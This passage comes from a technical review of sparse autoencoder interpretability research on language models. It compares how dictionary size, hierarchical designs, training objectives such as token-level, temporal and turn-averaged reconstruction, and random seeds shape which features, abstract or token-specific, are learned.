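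The Matryoshka dictionaries took about 50% longer to train. As dictionary size grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, they improved or held steady on almost all measures, while other designs often got worse. Much of the harm from increasing size therefore depends on how researchers train the dictionary. However, *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cautions that nesting does not guarantee that the same useful features will reappear across training runs or sparsity levels.

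Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, build the hierarchy into the dictionary. Each broad feature has its own small dictionary of narrower features, which can be active only when the broad one is. They trained this design on a billion activation vectors from Gemma-2-2B, using Wikipedia articles in several languages. One broad feature covers marriage, with narrower features for divorce and engagement. The examples include the Serbian "svadba" and the Hindi "shaadi", so here the hierarchy separates related subjects but not languages. The design also reconstructed activations better than an ordinary dictionary.

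*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows that two features that fire together do not necessarily form a hierarchy. In GPT-2 Small, one feature fired mainly on words for time, such as "today" and "morning". Another fired on "Republican" and "Democrat", always at positions where the time feature was weakly active. A test based only on when features fire would count the political feature as a narrower kind of time feature. *Tree SAE* therefore also requires both features to point towards the narrower concept. Its tree-shaped dictionaries matched Matryoshka ones on absorption and splitting but had more dead features.

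### Whether broad features return

Ordinary dictionaries may also regain lost features as they grow further. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that a model builds its activations from a fixed set of basic features, with only a few active at once. They prove that, under certain conditions, larger dictionaries recover more of these features, starting with the most common. A broad feature that disappears through splitting should therefore return once the dictionary is large enough, provided that training allows a suitable number of active features.

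One study tested dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on two large embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. Dictionaries with about 65,000 or 131,000 features were the best at recovering every level of three hierarchies (prefixes, geography and species). Some broad features disappeared at intermediate sizes but returned at larger ones. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of about 4,000 had matches in all five larger sizes.

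This result is compatible with what Leask and colleagues found. Peng and colleagues asked how many features of a small dictionary survive in larger ones, while Leask and colleagues asked how many in a larger dictionary are new. Most broad features could survive and still become a small minority. If 70% of 4,096 features each have one match in a dictionary of 131,072, those matches make up about 2% of the larger dictionary. The proportion of abstract features can therefore fall as a dictionary grows, even if their number does not.

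## The effect of the dictionary's training objective

Both Anthropic studies trained their dictionaries to reconstruct the activation of one token at a time, and their objectives differed only slightly, in the form of the sparsity penalty. The token-by-token objective therefore can't explain why abstract features appeared in Sonnet, but it may help explain why both studies found features for particular words. Experiments that replace this objective show how much a dictionary's contents depend on the loss.

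### Rebuilding one token at a time

The reconstruction loss is an average over token positions, with equal weight on each. Suppose the activation at position *t* is the sum of a part **s** that the whole passage shares, such as its topic or language, and a part $\mathbf{u}_t$ specific to the token, which averages to zero. The expected squared length of the activation is then

$$\mathbb{E}\|\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{u}_t\|_2^2 = \|\mathbf{s}\|_2^2 + \mathbb{E}\|\mathbf{u}_t\|_2^2$$

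A dictionary can lower its loss by reconstructing either the shared part or the token-specific part of an activation. If the shared part has a squared length of 1 and the token-specific part has a squared length of 4, the token-specific part makes up 80% of what the dictionary has to reconstruct.

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) point out in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* that the loss also does not reward keeping the two parts in separate features. A single feature for "the" in mathematical prose can partly reconstruct both, and the sparsity penalty favours one active feature over two.

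Information about the last few tokens stays prominent deep inside a model. *Tokenized SAEs* (Dooms and Wilhelm, 2025) compared GPT-2 Small's activations on full passages with its activations on only the last few tokens. Three tokens were generally enough for a good approximation throughout the network. Some short token sequences also occur more than a million times as often as an arbitrary sequence. A feature for a common word therefore lowers the loss far more often than a feature for a rare idea does.

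Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that 35% to 45% of the features in a public dictionary for GPT-2 Small mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. They labelled the first 21 features at layer 8 by hand, and 13 responded to one token or a small group, such as "solved", "addressed" and "resolved".

These figures measure something different from the count by Cho and colleagues, who found only 16 single-token features in all of GPT-2 Small's layers after the first two. Cho and colleagues required one word to dominate a feature's strongest activations by a wide margin, while Dooms and Wilhelm tested whether features respond to tokens presented without context. A feature for "the" in legal text might respond to an isolated "the" and still fire mostly in contracts.

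Large families of features for one word also occur well beyond the first layer, not only in one-layer models. Anthropic's one-layer model has a hundred or more features for "the". In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) searched layer 12 of a public Matryoshka dictionary and listed nearly 60 features that fire specifically on "the".

### Supplying the token separately

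If token features exist because the dictionary has to rebuild the token, then supplying the token some other way should free those features for something else. Dooms and Wilhelm tested this by adding a lookup table with one vector $\mathbf{v}_w$ for each vocabulary item *w*. When the current token is *w*, the reconstruction becomes

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_d + \mathbf{v}_w$$

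Each vector starts as a scaled copy of the model's activation on its token without context, and training then adjusts it. The encoder still receives the full activation, so features can respond to particular tokens but no longer have to.

In the resulting dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, fewer than 5% of features activated strongly on any single token presented alone. These dictionaries needed about 25% fewer active features than ordinary ones to reach the same reconstruction quality. The comparison somewhat favors the new design, because GPT-2's vocabulary adds about 50,000 vectors to a dictionary of 12,288 features.

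Dooms and Wilhelm also scored 20 features from each of five dictionaries for complexity and consistency, without knowing which dictionary each feature came from. Complexity runs from 1, for a feature that follows a single token, to 5, for one that follows a deep meaning. Consistency runs from 1, for no pattern, to 5, for a pattern without exceptions.

| Dictionary | Consistency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
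| Public GPT-2 dictionary | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| The same, with lookup table | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Fixed number of active features | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| The same, with lookup table | 4.2 | 3.0 |

Complexity rose in both pairs, although 20 features per dictionary is a small sample. In the first pair, a mistake also kept the lookup table from training, so it stayed at its initial values.

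Most of the remaining features were far from abstract. Dooms and Wilhelm sorted roughly the first 25 features of one tokenized dictionary into types. Only one, for film plots, responded to the theme of a whole text. Many of the others responded to parts of words, pairs of words or patterns with a gap, such as "to" and "and" with any token between them. Elsewhere in the dictionary, they found a feature for health hazards that covers injuries, illness and fumes, and another for the full names of famous people. Removing the need to reconstruct single tokens mostly made room for features that depend on slightly longer stretches of text.

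### Tying neighbouring tokens together

Bhalla and colleagues observe that a passage's subject usually stays the same from one token to the next, while its grammar changes constantly. Their temporal dictionaries therefore reserve 20% of the features for high-level information. Training optimizes both the high-level features alone and the full set to reconstruct each activation, as in a two-level Matryoshka dictionary.

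An extra term in the loss applies only to the high-level features. Take *N* pairs of neighbouring tokens from different passages. Let $\mathbf{z}_i$ be the high-level feature strengths on the second token of pair *i*, $\mathbf{z}'_i$ the strengths on the first, and *s* the cosine similarity. The term is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{s(\mathbf{z}_i,\mathbf{z}'_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s(\mathbf{z}_i,\mathbf{z}'_j)}}$$

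plus the same expression with the roles of the two tokens exchanged. It is small when a token's features resemble those of its own neighbour more than those of tokens from other passages.

With two pairs, a token with a similarity of 0.9 to its neighbour and 0.1 to the token from the other passage contributes about 0.37 to the loss. If both similarities are 0.9, it contributes about 0.69. Features that are always on therefore don't satisfy the objective, even though they never change between neighbouring tokens.

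The researchers trained dictionaries of about 16,000 features on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. To see what the features captured, they took tokens from exam questions and trained probes to predict the question's subject, which question the token came from and the token's part of speech. The temporal dictionaries did clearly better than ordinary and Matryoshka ones at predicting the subject and the question, and about as well at predicting the part of speech. The Matryoshka dictionaries had the same 20–80 split, so the split alone doesn't explain the improvement.

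The gain came with little loss of accuracy. For Gemma-2-2B, the temporal dictionary explained 75% of the variance, compared with 76% for the ordinary one. Both had an automated interpretability score of 0.83, which again suggests that such scores do not reflect differences of this kind.

The choice of which tokens to compare also affected the features. In Pythia-160M, the researchers paired each token with a random earlier one from the same passage instead of its immediate neighbour. The probes became 11 percentage points better at identifying the question, but 10 points worse at identifying the part of speech and 2 points worse at identifying the subject.

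A feature that stays on throughout a passage need not be abstract. The Arabic-script feature in the one-layer model would satisfy the temporal objective well, because Arabic text usually continues for many tokens. Der and colleagues note that an abstract feature may also fire on only a few scattered words. The objective therefore favours context features as well as some abstract ones. It also does not eliminate word features. When Bhalla and colleagues used a temporal dictionary to study human ratings of chatbot answers, one of the 15 features that differed most between rejected and preferred answers was labelled "the word the".

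### Averaging over a passage

Der and colleagues kept the ordinary reconstruction loss but changed what the dictionary has to rebuild. They averaged the activations over a whole turn in a conversation and trained on the average. In the simple model above, if the token-specific parts are independent of one another, the average over *L* tokens has an expected squared length of

$$\|\mathbf{s}\|_2^2 + \frac{1}{L}\,\mathbb{E}\|\mathbf{u}_t\|_2^2$$

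With the earlier values of 1 and 4, averaging over a turn of 64 tokens shrinks the second term from 4 to about 0.06, so the shared part makes up about 94% of the total instead of 20%. The second term shrinks less in real text, because words and formatting that recur throughout a passage do not average out.

The researchers trained dictionaries of 32,768 features on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. In one hand-picked example, the model's output gives 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9, but the right answer is 88. The turn-averaged dictionary had an active feature for incorrect answers to such puzzles. The most active features of an ordinary dictionary covered digits and numerical reasoning but not the error.

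On a larger sample, a language model judged which list of feature descriptions gave a more complete account of a turn, including its content, form and tone. The turn-averaged lists won 87.9% of their comparisons on average. But averaging discards the details that identify a particular text, so when the judge had to use the descriptions to pick the right text out of ten, it succeeded 73.9% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95.0% with the strongest token-level ones.

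Wang and colleagues compared several training objectives on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base. Each dictionary had 65,536 features and was trained on the same billion tokens from the Pile. The ordinary dictionary reconstructs the activation at a single token. The Mean-Chunk dictionary reconstructs the average activation over a span of 32 to 512 tokens. The Cross-Chunk dictionary takes the average activation over one span and predicts the average over a neighbouring span from the same document. The model processes the two spans separately.

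Cross-Chunk changes the target as well as the input. Two passages about the same event may use different words, so features for the event help more with the prediction than features for the wording. In one test, the researchers used each dictionary's features to find a passage's partner from the same document among 749 candidates, when the two passages shared few words. The partner ranked in the top five for 77.0% of passages with Cross-Chunk and 64.1% with a temporal dictionary.

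Mean-Chunk did better at detecting backtracking. After the researchers rewrote passages to remove cue words such as "wait", its chosen feature still detected backtracking in 66% of the rewritten passages, while the features from the ordinary and temporal dictionaries detected it in under 5%. This test was hard for the token-level dictionaries by design, because the rewriting also removed words that had triggered their features in the original passages.

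### What the census counted

In a blinded test by Wang and colleagues, the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash judged 1,000 random features from each dictionary. It rated 34.8% of the Mean-Chunk features as high-level, about twice the 17.2% in the ordinary dictionary. The 95% confidence intervals are about 32% to 38% and 15% to 20%, so sampling error can't explain the gap.

High-level features made up 16.8% of the temporal dictionary, no more than of the ordinary one. This may not contradict Bhalla and colleagues, who measured what information probes could recover, while the census counts features. Only a fifth of a temporal dictionary's features have to be consistent between neighbouring tokens. If the share of high-level features in that fifth had doubled from 17.2% to 34.4% and the rest had stayed the same, the total would have risen only to 20.6%, though a gain of that size should probably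 still have been visible.

"High-level" in the census also means something different from "abstract" as defined here. The rubric counts named entities as surface features, along with exact tokens, fixed phrases, markup and the spelling of program code. The Golden Gate Bridge feature might therefore fail if all ten texts shown to the judge named the bridge, even though the feature also fires on translations and photographs. A feature for medical writing could pass even if it never fired on medical text in another language. The census did not test features on translations or images, so 17.2% could overestimate or underestimate the share of abstract features.

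Every sampled feature counts equally, however often it activates. Dead features hardly affect the result, because fewer than 0.025% of features had been inactive over the previous ten million tokens. But a minority of features account for most of the activation in the ordinary dictionary. High-level features could therefore make up more or less than 17.2% of the dictionary's activity, depending on how common they are in that minority.

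The judge is another source of uncertainty. Hiding the names of the dictionaries keeps the judge from favouring a method, but it doesn't change how a language model decides what counts as a concept. The judge also did not see activation values. If it could not tell which token had activated a feature, it may have missed concepts that the ordinary dictionary marks on a single word of a long passage.

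Finally, averaging changes the input as well as the objective. A billion tokens provide a billion training examples for the ordinary dictionary but only about five million for Mean-Chunk. Both use about 128 active features per example, but an example is a single token for the ordinary dictionary and a whole span for Mean-Chunk. Averaging has already removed much of the detail about individual tokens from Mean-Chunk's input, so its higher share does not mean that it provides a better breakdown of the same activations.

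### Different features from the same recipe

Two training runs with the same objective can produce different features. The loss has many local minima, and the random seed that sets a dictionary's initial weights influences which one training reaches. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of dictionaries that differed only in this seed. They matched the features one to one to maximize average similarity, once using the encoder's directions and once using the decoder's. A feature counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

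In dictionaries of 131,000 features for an MLP block in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of features were shared. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found much more agreement with a smaller dictionary and a looser test:

| | Paulo and Belrose | Paulo and Belrose | Gerasimov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3 8B | Pythia-160M | GPT-2 |
| Site | MLP block | MLP block, layer 6 | Residual stream, layer 7 |
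| Features | 131,000 | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Directions compared | Encoder and decoder | Encoder and decoder | Decoder only |
| Result | 30% shared by two runs | 42% shared by two runs | 75% average chance of reappearing in another run |

Some of the variation comes from how the dictionaries are trained. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training. Dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more than those that keep a fixed number of features active. Both Anthropic studies used an L1 penalty, so the 30% figure may be too low for them. But Sonnet's dictionaries have 8 to 256 times as many features as Llama's, which should reduce the overlap.

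Features that have no match in another run are often meaningful. In one run on Pythia-160M, a feature fired on definite articles and other common words in formal and legal language, and its automatic description scored 0.91 out of 1. It resembles a token-in-context feature, like the one for "the" in mathematics, but it did not appear in the other run. The feature paired with it there had a similarity of only 0.27 and a vaguer description about punctuation and short connecting words. Across nine runs, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight.

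Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 dictionaries and compared stable features, which reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, with unstable ones, which reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable features fired less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. They also followed the form of the text more closely. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their automatic descriptions but in only 11.3% of those for stable features. Descriptions of stable features more often referred to phrases, grammatical roles and broader meanings.

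Removing unstable features did little damage to the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable ones to compensate for their lower frequency. Together, the unstable features still covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not simply noise, but each run divided that region along different directions.

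In GPT-2, chance in dictionary training seems to affect features for surface patterns more than features for broader meanings. This gives some reassurance that abstract features are stable, but unstable features also tend to be rare, as are many of the features for people and places in Sonnet's largest dictionary. It is unknown whether a feature for a particular bridge, for example, would appear again in a second training run.

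### Comparing dictionaries made with different recipes

Wang and colleagues doubled the share of high-level features without changing the model or the layer. If two models' dictionaries were trained with different recipes, a twofold difference in that share is therefore weak evidence that the models themselves differ. Public dictionary families can differ by much more. For example, the prevalence of single-token features differs 46-fold between the Gemma and Llama dictionaries.

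Finding a feature is also stronger evidence about the model than failing to find one. If a feature passes tests on new text and changes the model's output when researchers alter it, it reflects something in the model, even if another training run would have divided the activations differently. A feature that researchers don't find may be missing only from that run. For example, Bricken and colleagues found no clear counterpart to emotion neurons in their dictionaries for a one-layer model, but a different seed or objective might have produced an emotion feature from the same activations.

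Anthropic's two recipes are much more similar than those Wang and colleagues compared. To test whether the remaining differences affect abstractness, researchers would have to train dictionaries with both recipes on the same layer of one model, using several seeds for each, and judge random samples of features with the same rubric.
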